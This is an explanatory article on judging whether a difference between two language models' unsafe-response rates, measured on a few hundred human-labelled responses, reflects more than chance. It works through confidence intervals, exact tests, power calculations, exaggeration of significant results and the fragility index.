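# Statistical confidence when small human-annotated samples compare two safety rates

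## What does a difference between two safety rates claim?

A safety rate is the share of a defined set of responses that receives a given safety label. For a language model, the set is typically a few hundred answers to prompts, and the label is "safe" or "unsafe". People called annotators assign these labels. Some developers also use an automated judge, a second model that labels responses cheaply but makes errors of its own. Developers use safety rates to decide whether a new version of a model can replace the old one, and outside researchers use them to compare products. They usually publish a difference, such as that the new model gave unsafe responses less often than the old one. The methods for judging such a difference are much older than language models. They come mostly from sample surveys and from clinical trials, which compare rates of death or relapse under two treatments much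 as developers compare rates of unsafe responses from two models.

Take a developer who has annotators label 200 responses from an old model and 200 from its successor, with these results:

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30 | 170 | 200 | 15% |
| New model | 16 | 184 | 200 | 8% |

The new model received fewer unsafe labels on the 400 labelled responses, which is hard to dispute. But the developer wants to make a claim about responses that nobody has labelled. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish three kinds of claim using an imaginary drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on standard care. Saying that survival in the trial was higher on the new treatment is a descriptive claim. Saying that it would also be higher among patients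 in general is an inferential claim. Calling the new treatment "superior" is an evaluative claim, which depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and cost. "The new model is safer" is also an evaluative claim. It requires an inference from the 400 responses to the rest, and agreement that the unsafe rate captures what people mean by safety.

### From a prompt to a difference

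The inference starts with a population of prompts, such as everything users will send to the model over the next three months. The developer cannot label them all, so they take a sample. If the sample is random, the number of difficult prompts in it varies by chance, and a second sample would give a somewhat different unsafe rate. If the safety team wrote the prompts instead, the rate may be too high or too low in every repetition, because the prompts lean towards the harms the team had in mind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) assumes that the questions are drawn at random from a much larger, unseen set of possible questions. This is an idealisation, and many safety test sets were not drawn this way.

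Each model then generates its answers, usually partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer once and an unsafe one the next time. A setting called temperature controls the degree of randomness. This variation can make two evaluations of one model differ by more than the reported gap between two different models, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models. There are also errors that more sampling would not average out. For example, if the public uses a model behind a content filter, a developer who tests it without the filter will overstate the unsafe rate each time.

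Annotators may label a borderline response as either safe or unsafe, and tired annotators sometimes make mistakes. Other labelling errors run in one direction, as when all the annotators read the guidelines strictly, or all miss a kind of harm that takes expert knowledge to recognise.

The developer calculates each model's rate from the labels and subtracts one rate from the other. The chance errors in the two rates do not cancel, so the difference is less certain than either rate alone. Errors that consistently push the rates in one direction cancel if they are equally large for both models. If strict annotators add 3 percentage points to each rate, the difference is still 7 points. If they add 3 points only to the old model's rate, perhaps because its blunter tone puts them off, the true difference is 4 points.

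### One table, several headlines

The risk difference is one rate minus the other, here 15% − 8% = 7 percentage points, or 7 fewer unsafe responses in every 100. The relative reduction divides this difference by the old rate, which gives 7/15, or 47%. A third measure, the odds ratio, is common in medical papers. The odds of an unsafe response are the unsafe count divided by the safe count, which is 30/170 = 0.176 for the old model and 16/184 = 0.087 for the new one. Dividing the new odds by the old gives an odds ratio of 0.49.

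The safe rate rose from 85% to 92%, so the unsafe rate fell from 15% to 8%. This change can be correctly described as "unsafe responses nearly halved", "7 points lower" or "safe responses up 8%" (92/85 is 1.08), but the three descriptions sound quite different. A developer who wants to impress will choose the first, and a competitor will probably choose the last.

The relative reduction doesn't show how common the problem was at the start. A fall from 0.15% to 0.08% is also a 47% reduction, but it removes only 7 unsafe responses in 10,000. Readers also tend to mistake the odds ratio for a ratio of rates. In the example this matters little, because the odds ratio is close to the ratio of rates, which is 0.53. With rates of 60% and 32%, the ratio of rates would still be 0.53 but the odds ratio would be 0.31, and reading that as a 69% reduction would greatly overstate the actual 47%. Readers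 can calculate any of these measures from the two rates and their counts. The risk difference is the most convenient one for thinking about error, because it is a simple subtraction.

### How much of the difference could be chance?

If the developer repeated the comparison many times with new prompts, responses and labels, the difference would vary. It might be 7 points one time, 4 the next and 9 another. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate over such repetitions. For a rate *p* from *n* independent labels, it is approximately √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 2.5 points for the old model and 1.9 for the new one. For two separate samples, the squared standard errors add, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.5² + 1.9²), about 3.2 points.

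A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The simplest formula extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives a 95% interval of 0.8 to 13.2 points in the example. The data are therefore fairly compatible with the new model being barely better than the old one, and also with it eliminating most of the old model's unsafe responses.

The "95%" describes the procedure. Over many repeated studies, 95% of the intervals computed this way should contain the true difference. The share that actually contain it is called the coverage. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) notes that Jerzy Neyman, who devised the method, insisted that coverage belongs to a long run of intervals from valid applications, not to any single interval. So it is wrong to say that the true difference has a 95% probability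 of lying between 0.8 and 13.2. People still make this mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including researchers and teachers of statistics. Presenting results as intervals rather than p-values reduced some errors, but many remained.

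The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if a chosen hypothesis (usually that the two models have the same unsafe rate) and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. By convention, many fields call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so the example is significant at about 0.03. Many published gaps between models are not significant. In the reanalysis of a public multi-model comparison in *evalci*, a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

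A p-value is calculated by assuming that the models are equally safe, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that they are. More important for safety rates, Greenland and colleagues point out that the p-value tests all the assumptions together, including those about how the data were produced and how the researcher chose which result to present. A small p-value means that the data fit these assumptions poorly as a set, but it does not show which one is wrong. The faulty assumption may be about the choice of prompts rather than the equality of the models.

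### Why more labels do not cure a bias

Chance error of this kind is called random error. It shrinks as labels are added, but halving the standard error takes four times as many labels. Bias is error that goes in the same direction in every repetition, and collecting more labels in the same way does not change it.

More labels can even make a confidence interval less likely to contain the true difference. Suppose the new model's unsafe rate in everyday use is only 3 points lower than the old one's, but the developer's prompts closely resemble the new model's training material, and on such prompts the difference is 7 points. With 200 labels per model, about 76% of the developer's 95% intervals would contain the true 3 points, mostly because the intervals are so wide. With 2,000 labels per model, the intervals would be narrower, typically running from 5 to 9 points, and only about 2% would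 contain the true difference.

### The quantity behind the number

Whether a prompt list is biased depends on what the developer wanted to know. A list of hostile prompts gives a poor estimate of the unsafe rate in ordinary use but may give a good estimate of the rate under attack. In statistics, the estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. The estimator is the procedure for estimating it (here, subtracting one sample rate from the other), and the estimate is the result, 7 points.

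Drug regulators made the term part of their formal guidance in ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). ICH is the international body that harmonises technical requirements for medicines. It asks those who run trials to define the estimand first and to let the design and the analysis follow from it. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, carried the framework over to machine learning. For a comparison of safety rates, the parts of the definition would look roughly like this:

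| In a clinical trial | In a comparison of two models |
|---|---|
| Treatments | Exact model versions, with system prompt, temperature and filters |
| Population of patients | The prompts to which the result should apply |
| Outcome for each patient | The label, under a written definition of "unsafe" and from a stated kind of judge |
| Events that disturb the outcome | Blocked, empty or cut-off responses, and how they count |
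| Summary over the population | Difference between the two unsafe rates |

Every row can change the answer. Suppose two studies both report a fall in the unsafe rate from 15% to 8%. The first takes one response per prompt and reports the share of responses that are unsafe. The second takes ten responses per prompt and counts the prompt as unsafe if at least one response is. If each response has the same probability *p* of being unsafe, the second study's rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is about 15% when *p* is 1.6% and about 8% when *p* is 0.8%. The new model therefore produces 7 fewer unsafe responses per 100 in the first study, but only 0.8 fewer in the second. Both measures are valid, since some users ask once and others keep pressing "regenerate". But comparing a rate from one study with a rate from the other would be a mistake, which Chouldechova and colleagues liken to comparing two-year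 survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

The choice of population can even determine which model has the higher success rate. Binette and Reiter give results for two older models on a test of following formatting instructions. Llama 2 7b succeeded on 88% of the easy questions and 36% of the hard ones, while Mistral 7b succeeded on 80% and 45%. On a test that mixes the two kinds of question, Llama has the higher overall rate if more than about 53% are easy, and otherwise Mistral does.

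The row on disturbing events covers a problem that trial statisticians have argued over for years. Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues describe a trial in which some patients take a rescue medication. One standard analysis includes these patients' results after the rescue and another excludes the patients, but neither shows what the treatment would have achieved without the rescue medication. A content filter raises the same problem. If the filter had replaced 40 of the new model's 200 responses with a stock refusal, counting those as safe would give an unsafe rate of 16/200, or 8%, and leaving them out would give 16/160, or 10%. Neither figure measures how often the model would have responded unsafely without the filter.

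The estimand also determines how much random variation to allow for. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, written for the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. If the developer cares only about the prompts in the set, the uncertainty is smaller because it doesn't include the chance involved in selecting them. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population, as NIST's announcement, *New Report*, notes. The usual simple formula is valid for the population, which is what most people who quote a safety rate have in mind, but it gives too wide an interval for the fixed set.

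For that purpose, the conventional interval accounts for chance in which prompts and responses reached the annotators. It also accounts for isolated labelling slips, because the scatter they cause is already present in the counts. It does not account for differences between the sampled prompts and the ones users send, or between the tested settings and the product's. It also omits labelling errors that lean in one direction, especially those that affect one model more than the other, and the possibility that the developer ran several comparisons and published the most flattering one. The formula uses only the four counts in the table, so a study with all of these faults would produce the same range, 0.8 to 13.2 points, as a study with none if their counts matched.

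## How wide is the interval around a small-sample difference?

The range of 0.8 to 13.2 points in the running example comes from the formula that textbooks usually give first. Statisticians call it the Wald interval, after Abraham Wald. For unsafe rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, from *n*₁ and *n*₂ separate labels, it is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

In the running example, where the standard error is about 3.2 points, the interval is 7 ± 6.2 points. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent values is approximately normally distributed. It also calculates the standard error from the observed rates instead of the true ones. Both approximations work well in large samples but can be very inaccurate in small ones.

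### Where the textbook formula breaks

Wald intervals are least reliable when unsafe responses are rare. Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 2% and annotators label 100 of its responses. About 13% of such samples contain no unsafe responses, since 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.13. The observed rate and estimated standard error are then both zero, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0. Mostly because of these samples, only about 87% of Wald intervals would contain the true rate, compared with about 94% if the true rate were 50%. A sample with one unsafe response in 100 gives an interval from about −1% to 3%, which includes impossible negative rates.

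Wald intervals for a difference have the same faults. If neither of two models gives an unsafe response in 100 attempts, the interval for the difference is 0 to 0, as if the developer had proved that the models are equally safe. These faults also occur with real data. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) plotted Wald intervals for several models on a public tool-use test with 20 questions. Some intervals had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

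### Wilson's interval for one rate

Edwin Wilson published a better interval for a single rate in 1927. It contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the true rate being tested.

The new model's observed rate is 8%. If its true rate were 5%, the standard error would be √(0.05 × 0.95/200), or 1.54 points, and an observed rate up to 3.02 points away would be acceptable. The observed 8% is 3 points away, so 5% just stays in. If the true rate were 12.6%, the standard error would be 2.35 points, and 8% would again be just close enough. The Wilson interval is therefore 5.0% to 12.6%. It reaches further up than down because, at these low rates, a higher true rate produces more scatter. A formula gives both ends directly, with *z* = 1.96:

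[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For the old model, the formula gives an interval of 10.7% to 20.6%. It never produces a negative rate, and the interval doesn't shrink to zero width when the count is zero. For example, 0 unsafe responses out of 100 give an interval of 0% to 3.7%.

The two models' intervals overlap between 10.7% and 12.6%, but the data can still show a difference between the models. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian framework for evaluating language models, recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals do not overlap. That rule is too strict for two separate samples. For the models to have the same rate, the old model's rate would have to be near the bottom of its interval and the new model's near the top of its own, and both happening together is much less likely than either alone.

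### Newcombe's interval for the difference

Robert Newcombe's hybrid interval combines the Wilson intervals for the two rates and allows for this. It uses the distances from each observed rate to the ends of that rate's Wilson interval. The old model's 15% is 4.3 points above the lower end and 5.6 points below the upper end. For the new model's 8%, the distances are 3.0 and 4.6 points.

The true difference would be smaller than 7 points if the old model's rate were lower than observed, or the new model's higher. The lower limit for the difference therefore combines the distance down to the old model's lower limit with the distance up to the new model's upper limit. Because the errors are independent, we add the squares of these distances and take the square root, which gives √(4.3² + 4.6²) = 6.3 and a lower limit of 7 − 6.3 = 0.7. The upper limit uses the other two distances, which combine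 to √(5.6² + 3.0²) = 6.4, so it is 7 + 6.4 = 13.4. Newcombe's interval is 0.7 to 13.4 points, almost the same as Wald's.

Newcombe compared eleven methods in 1998 and, according to NCSS's software manual *Two Proportions*, recommended this modification of the Wilson method. A spreadsheet is enough to compute it.

### Three alternatives

Alan Agresti and Brian Caffo proposed an even simpler correction in 2000. The developer adds one imaginary safe response and one imaginary unsafe response to each model's counts, then uses the Wald formula. In the example, the rates become 31/202 and 17/202, and the interval is 0.7 to 13.2 percentage points. The calculation can be done by hand, and a zero count no longer gives a standard error of zero. However, the extra responses pull both rates towards 50%, which shrinks the estimated difference slightly when the samples are the same size.

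The Miettinen–Nurminen interval, from 1985, applies Wilson's reasoning to the difference itself. For each possible true difference, a computer finds the pair of rates that differ by exactly that amount and best fit the counts, then uses that pair to calculate the standard error. The interval contains every difference that is close enough to the observed 7 points, given its standard error. Here it runs from 0.8 to 13.5 points. The method works well with low counts, but it needs software because the limits have no simple formula. Bowyer and colleagues say that Newcombe's interval is not available in standard libraries, but R users have a choice of good methods. PSI AIMS's *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R* lists packages that calculate score intervals, the family that includes Wilson's and Miettinen–Nurminen, and says that the Wald method "is not recommended".

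A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for each unsafe rate before seeing the labels. The prior is usually uniform, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Updating it with the labels gives a beta distribution with parameters 1 + (unsafe count) and 1 + (safe count), here Beta(31, 171) for the old model and Beta(17, 185) for the new one. To get an interval for the difference, we draw thousands of pairs of rates, one from each distribution, and subtract the new model's rate from the old model's. The middle 95% of these differences runs from about 0.7 to 13.3 percentage points.

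If the prior is right, the true difference lies inside this interval with 95% probability, which is the meaning people wrongly give to a confidence interval. The same draws give a probability of about 98.6% that the new model has the lower unsafe rate. But these probabilities depend on the prior, and a uniform prior is hard to defend as anyone's real opinion because it makes an unsafe rate above 50% as likely as one below. The prior matters a lot with 10 labels per model but hardly at all with 200.

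The methods give different intervals when the counts are small. The right-hand column shows a study with 60 labels per model, in which the old model gave 3 unsafe responses and the new one gave none.

| Method | 30/200 against 16/200 | 3/60 against 0/60 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.8 to 13.2 | −0.5 to 10.5 |
| Newcombe | 0.7 to 13.4 | −1.9 to 13.7 |
| Agresti–Caffo | 0.7 to 13.2 | −2.0 to 11.7 |
| Miettinen–Nurminen | 0.8 to 13.5 | −1.2 to 13.8 |
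| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.7 to 13.3 | −1.4 to 12.5 |

In the larger study, the choice of interval method moves the limits by at most 0.3 points, which is too little to matter in practice. In the smaller study, the Wald interval is clearly the narrowest, because the new model's observed rate of zero adds nothing to the standard error. All five intervals include a difference of zero.

### An interval for "nearly halved"

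The relative reduction needs its own interval. The ratio of the new rate to the old is 0.53, and ratios scatter unevenly: they cannot fall below 0 but can rise without limit. Medical statisticians therefore work with the logarithm of the ratio, which is closer to normally distributed. Its standard error is approximately

√(1/16 − 1/200 + 1/30 − 1/200) = 0.29

The logarithm of 0.53 is −0.63, so the interval on that scale is −0.63 ± 0.57. Converting back gives ratios from 0.30 to 0.95, or a reduction of between 5% and 70%. Unsafe responses nearly halved in the 400 labels, but the true reduction could easily be a twentieth or two-thirds. The formula fails if either model has no unsafe responses, because it divides by zero.

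### What zero unsafe responses can prove

If none of a model's *n* independent responses is unsafe, the 95% upper bound on its true unsafe rate is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is about 3% for 0 out of 100 and about 0.3% for 0 out of 1,000. The rule follows from the probability of seeing no unsafe responses, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the true unsafe rate is *p*. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

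The rule gives a one-sided bound, with the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side. The Clopper–Pearson interval of 1934, which uses exact binomial probabilities, allows only 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit for 0 out of 100 is 3.6%. It always has at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

In the study with 60 labels per model, the upper bound on the new model's unsafe rate is 4.9%, close to the old model's observed rate of 5% (3/60). The new model could therefore be about as unsafe as the old one appeared to be, despite its perfect score on 60 prompts.

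### Exact tests and Fisher's caution

With counts this low, many researchers use a test that avoids the normal approximation. The best known is Fisher's exact test, which holds the total number of unsafe responses fixed, here at 3. If the models are equally safe, every set of 3 responses among the 120 is equally likely to be the unsafe set. The probability that all 3 come from the old model is then (60 × 59 × 58)/(120 × 119 × 118), or 0.122. The opposite result, with all 3 from the new model, is just as extreme and just as probable, so the two-sided p-value is 0.24.

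Fisher's test is conservative, meaning that it produces false alarms less often than the stated 5%. This happens because the test fixes the total number of unsafe responses, and a small total can be split between the models in very few ways. With 60 labels per model, three unsafe responses can split 3–0, 2–1, 1–2 or 0–3, so the p-value is either 0.24 or 1, and no split is significant. Even a 5–0 split gives 0.057. If the new model had no unsafe responses, the old model would need at least 6 for the difference to be significant. If both models had a true unsafe rate of 2.5%, the test would wrongly report a difference in only about 2 comparisons in 1,000, although the developer had agreed to accept 50. Because the test is so conservative, it also misses real differences.

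Bowyer and colleagues describe Patricia Altham's 1969 finding that Fisher's one-sided test gives the same answer as a Bayesian analysis with priors biased against the finding being tested. In the running example, this amounts to adding one safe response to the old model's results and one unsafe response to the new model's.

George Barnard objected that experimenters do not normally fix the total number of unsafe responses. Here, the developer chose to label 60 responses per model but did not choose how many of the 120 would be unsafe, which turned out to be 3. Barnard's test, from 1945, therefore fixes only the sample sizes. The version in most software ranks all possible pairs of counts by how many standard errors separate the two rates. For every unsafe rate the two models might share, it then calculates the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, and it reports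 the largest of these probabilities as the p-value. Because the total can vary, there are many more possible results, so the p-values are less coarse. For 3 unsafe responses against 0, the p-value is about 0.1.

Boschloo's test, from 1970, follows the same steps but ranks the results by their Fisher p-value. Its p-value is never larger than Fisher's, and it still keeps the rate of false alarms at or below 5%. Both tests need more computation than Fisher's, which was a serious objection in 1945 but no longer is. The strongest remaining argument for Fisher's test is that the total gives almost no information about which model is safer, so a test can reasonably treat it as known. For a developer with a few hundred labels, Boschloo's test seems the better default. In the running example, the p-value is 0.041 with Fisher's test and 0.028 with the ordinary normal approximation, so the choice of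 test can matter even there.

### How often do the simple intervals fail?

Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* argues for standard errors based on the central limit theorem. These work for any score with finite variance, provided there is "a large number of questions", and Miller sees no need for a more elaborate method in ordinary cases. The paper does not define "large". Based on a sample-size calculation, it advises that new tests have at least 1,000 questions, but its illustrations apply the same formulas to a coding test with 164.

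Bowyer and colleagues replied with simulations. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), making 80,000 in total. They repeated the whole exercise five times. Since they knew every true rate, they could count how often each kind of interval contained it.

For one model and 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. The bootstrap, which estimates scatter by repeatedly resampling the data, also fell short. Wilson's interval and the Bayesian one came close to the 95% target at every sample size. For the difference between two independent models, Wald intervals again fell well below the target in small samples, while Bayesian intervals were close to it. Intervals for the odds ratio derived from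 Fisher's test contained the true value more often than the target. With 10 questions per model, 17% of them were infinitely wide.

The main experiment draws the true rates from a uniform distribution, which the Bayesian method also uses as its prior. When the prior matches the distribution of the true rates, 95% Bayesian intervals are mathematically guaranteed to have 95% coverage on average. The good Bayesian results are therefore not evidence that the method would do well elsewhere. The Wald and Wilson intervals use no prior, so the poor Wald results and the good Wilson results are evidence of how well those methods work.

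The paper addresses this problem with further simulations in which the prior was wrong. In some, the true rates clustered around 50%, 83% or 17%, which is close to the old model's unsafe rate in the running example. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, though this faded quickly as the data grew. Other simulations used fixed true rates, including pairs such as 95% and 87%. (The text gives the gaps between the fixed pairs as 0.3 and 0.8, but the plots show 0.03 and 0.08, which must be right, since a rate of 0.5 cannot fall by 0.8.) The paper concludes that Bayesian coverage generally does not fall below that of the Wald method and is often better. This is more believable than the stronger claim the main experiment suggests.

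In a later study, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) avoids the uniform draw by simulating twelve fixed success rates between 2% and 98%. With 100 items, an interval closely related to Wald's had 91.4% coverage and Wilson's had 94.6%. Arawjo also criticises Miller's guidance for relying on Wald intervals, which he considers unrealistic for small custom test sets, and advises strongly against the bootstrap below 100 items. However, he reports that Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method for models answering the same prompts gets worse beyond about 125 items. His own recommendations for comparing two models cover only that paired design, so they do not settle which interval is best for two separate samples.

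Bowyer and colleagues accept the central limit theorem for tests with thousands of questions, and Miller wants tests to have at least a thousand, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Most human evaluations can afford only a few hundred labels, fewer than either figure. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size at which the Wald interval becomes safe, and they are right, because its reliability depends on more than the number of labels. Its coverage is near 95% for middling rates but much lower near 0% and 100%, where safety rates often lie, and an average coverage such as 92.5% hides this spread. The number of responses that received the rarer label matters most. The Wald interval is adequate with 30 and 16 unsafe responses but not with 3 and 0, even if those counts came from 600 labels per model. Newcombe's interval is easy to compute and works in both cases, so there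 is little reason to report Wald's.

All of these methods, including the exact tests, assume that the labels are independent draws with one fixed probability per model. If that assumption is wrong, changing the formula does not fix the problem. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than this assumption predicts, especially when models act as agents on multi-step tasks. Related prompts can also increase the variance. In the running example, the Wald interval would reach zero if the true variance of the difference were only 27% larger than the formula gives.

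## How many labelled responses are enough?

With 200 labels per model, the interval in the running example barely excludes zero. If the true rates are 15% and 8% and the developer repeats the study, the new estimated difference will fall below 7 points about half the time, and many of those lower estimates will not be significant. Statisticians call the probability that a study detects a true difference of a given size its power, and they conventionally aim for at least 80%. A developer can calculate power before paying for any labels.

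### From power to a sample size

A difference is significant at the usual level if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true difference, so if the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all studies would miss it. For 80% of estimates to clear the threshold, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. With *n* labels per model, the standard error is the square root of [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/*n*. Setting the true difference equal to 2.8 of these and solving for *n* gives

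*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.8, before rounding. For 15% against 8%, the bracket is 0.1275 + 0.0736 = 0.2011 and the squared difference is 0.0049, so the developer needs about 322 labels per model. For 90% power the number rises to about 431. A developer who plans to use Fisher's exact test needs about 350 for 80% power, because that test is conservative.

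The same reasoning gives the power of a study whose size is already fixed. With 200 labels per model, the standard error is 3.2 points. A true difference of 7 points is 2.2 standard errors, which gives a power of about 60%, so the developer had about a 40% chance of missing an improvement that nearly halves the unsafe rate. For 80% power with 200 labels per model, the new model's true rate would have to be 6.4% or lower.

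Some papers do this calculation with Cohen's *h*, which measures the distance between two rates on a scale where the random scatter is about the same at every rate. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 200 per group gives 80% power when *h* is at least 0.28, and that an *h* of 0.20 would take about 393 per group. In the running example, where unsafe responses fall from 15% to 8%, *h* is 0.22. Cohen's rule of thumb calls an *h* of 0.2 a small effect, but that label describes this fall poorly.

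The two samples don't need to be the same size. If the developer already had 1,000 labels for the old model, about 150 for the new one would give 80% power. But the older labels may come from different annotators following different guidelines, which can itself create a difference between the measured rates.

The hard part is choosing the two rates to put into the formula. They can come from a pilot study, but Gelman and Carlin (2014) warn in *Beyond Power Calculations* that pilots are small and the ones that look promising tend to overstate the effect. The developer can instead choose rates that differ by the smallest amount that would matter in practice. Gelman and Carlin object that this difference can also be larger than the true effect, but using it still seems reasonable for a safety comparison. If a 2-point improvement would not change the decision to release a model, failing to detect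 it matters little. The developer should also calculate the power for several plausible pairs of rates, since the true rates are not known in advance.

The formula assumes that the labels are independent and accurate, and that the results are analysed only once, at the end. Labelling errors usually increase the number needed, and so does checking the results repeatedly as they arrive.

### Rare harms

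The number of labels needed grows quickly as unsafe responses become rarer. Every row of this table except the running example is for a new model that halves the unsafe rate and a test with 80% power to detect the change.

| True unsafe rates | Labels per model | Unsafe responses expected |
|---|---|---|
| 15% against 8% | 322 | 48 and 26 |
| 10% against 5% | 432 | 43 and 22 |
| 4% against 2% | 1,140 | 46 and 23 |
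| 2% against 1% | 2,320 | 46 and 23 |
| 1% against 0.5% | 4,670 | 47 and 23 |
| 0.2% against 0.1% | 23,500 | 47 and 24 |

The last column hardly changes because, for rare outcomes, chance variation depends almost entirely on the number of unsafe responses. Detecting a halving of the unsafe rate takes about 70 unsafe responses in total, however many safe ones the annotators read. With 200 labels per model and unsafe rates of 2% and 1%, the developer would expect 4 and 2 unsafe responses, or 6 in total.

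Many questions about severe harms are too expensive to answer by labelling a random sample of ordinary traffic. A developer can use prompts that provoke more unsafe responses, but the result is then the unsafe-response rate on those prompts rather than in ordinary traffic.

### How small are human evaluations in practice?

The best-known count of how many items people rate in such comparisons comes from language-processing research before chatbots became widespread. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers presented at EMNLP 2019, a large conference in the field. In each, people had rated the output of a new model and of the best existing one on a numbered scale. Only 18% of the comparisons used more than 200 items, and 69% used 100 or fewer.

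Card and colleagues used simulation to estimate the power of such studies. They assumed a true difference between two models and realistic variation among items and raters, generated many artificial data sets, tested each one and calculated the share with significant results. The most common design had three raters and 100 items. It was underpowered, given the variation found in most of the real data sets they examined, unless the models differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, a large gap equal to 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The same method works for any design too complicated for a formula.

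Automated tests had the same problem. On SST-2, where models classify 1,821 sentences as positive or negative, Card and colleagues estimated that 80% power required an improvement of about 1 percentage point. The improvements claimed in the papers they surveyed averaged 0.57 points.

These figures describe papers from 2019 and mostly concern ratings or accuracy, so they do not measure the size of today's safety evaluations, but the advice has not changed. The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) still cites Card and colleagues for the point that small samples reduce power and exaggerate effects. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends calculating the sample size in advance from a clinically meaningful difference, but acknowledges that time, funding and the need for human review often limit the number of cases.

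### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

Low power also distorts the differences that researchers do find. Suppose the true unsafe rates are 12% and 9%, a difference of 3 points. With 200 labels per model, the standard error is about 3.1 points and the power is only 16%. An estimate has to be at least 6 points to be significant, so every significant estimate is at least twice the true difference.

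Gelman and Carlin call this a type M error, for magnitude. They measure it by the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true difference. A type S error, for sign, is a significant result in the wrong direction, such as a finding that the safer model is less safe. With 200 labels per model, the normal approximation gives these values:

| True unsafe rates | Power | Average size of a significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
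|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% against 8% | 60% | 9.1 points | 1.3 | Almost none |
| 12% against 9% | 16% | 7.6 points | 2.5 | 1% |
| 11% against 10% | 6% | 7.3 points | 7 | 18% |

When the true difference falls from 7 points to 1, the average statistically significant estimate falls only from 9.1 to 7.3. The 7-point difference in the running example is therefore about what we would expect from a significant result at this sample size, even if the true difference were tiny.

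Gelman and Carlin re-examined a survey of 2,972 people that was still far too small for its question. In the survey, the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child, a statistically significant result with a standard error of 3.3 points. But earlier research on births had mostly found differences of around 1 point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from such a survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the difference eightfold on average.

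In *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016), Gelman writes that he would not typically use these tools directly, because he does not want to summarise evidence by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising, since the original article recommends the calculations both before and after data collection. The criticism is fair but does not affect the arithmetic. A more serious limitation is that the calculation requires a guess at the true difference, based on outside evidence. The exaggeration also comes from paying attention only to significant results. If a developer publishes every comparison, the estimates are right on average, though each is still imprecise.

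Researchers sometimes put the observed difference into the power formula instead of guessing the true difference. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, for example, reports an "achieved power" above 0.99 for its main comparison, which had an observed gap of 12.8 points. Card and colleagues advise against this. Power calculated this way is only the p-value in another form, so a result exactly at the significance threshold has an observed power of about 50%, whatever the sample size. Observed power cannot show whether the study was large enough, because overestimating the difference also inflates the power.

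### The fragility index

Doctors have adopted a more intuitive measure of how narrowly a result reached significance, called the fragility index. It is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for the result to lose its significance. Walsh and colleagues proposed it in 2014, according to *Are orthopaedic randomized controlled trials as statistically fragile as portrayed* (Oeding, Ayeni and colleagues, 2024). To find it, we take the group with fewer events, change one non-event to an event, recalculate Fisher's exact test, and repeat until the p-value is at least 0.05.

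The running example has a fragility index of 1. With 30 unsafe responses against 16, Fisher's p-value is 0.041. If an annotator had labelled one more of the new model's responses unsafe (30 against 17), the p-value would be about 0.06. If annotators labelled the 400 responses again, they would probably change more than one label.

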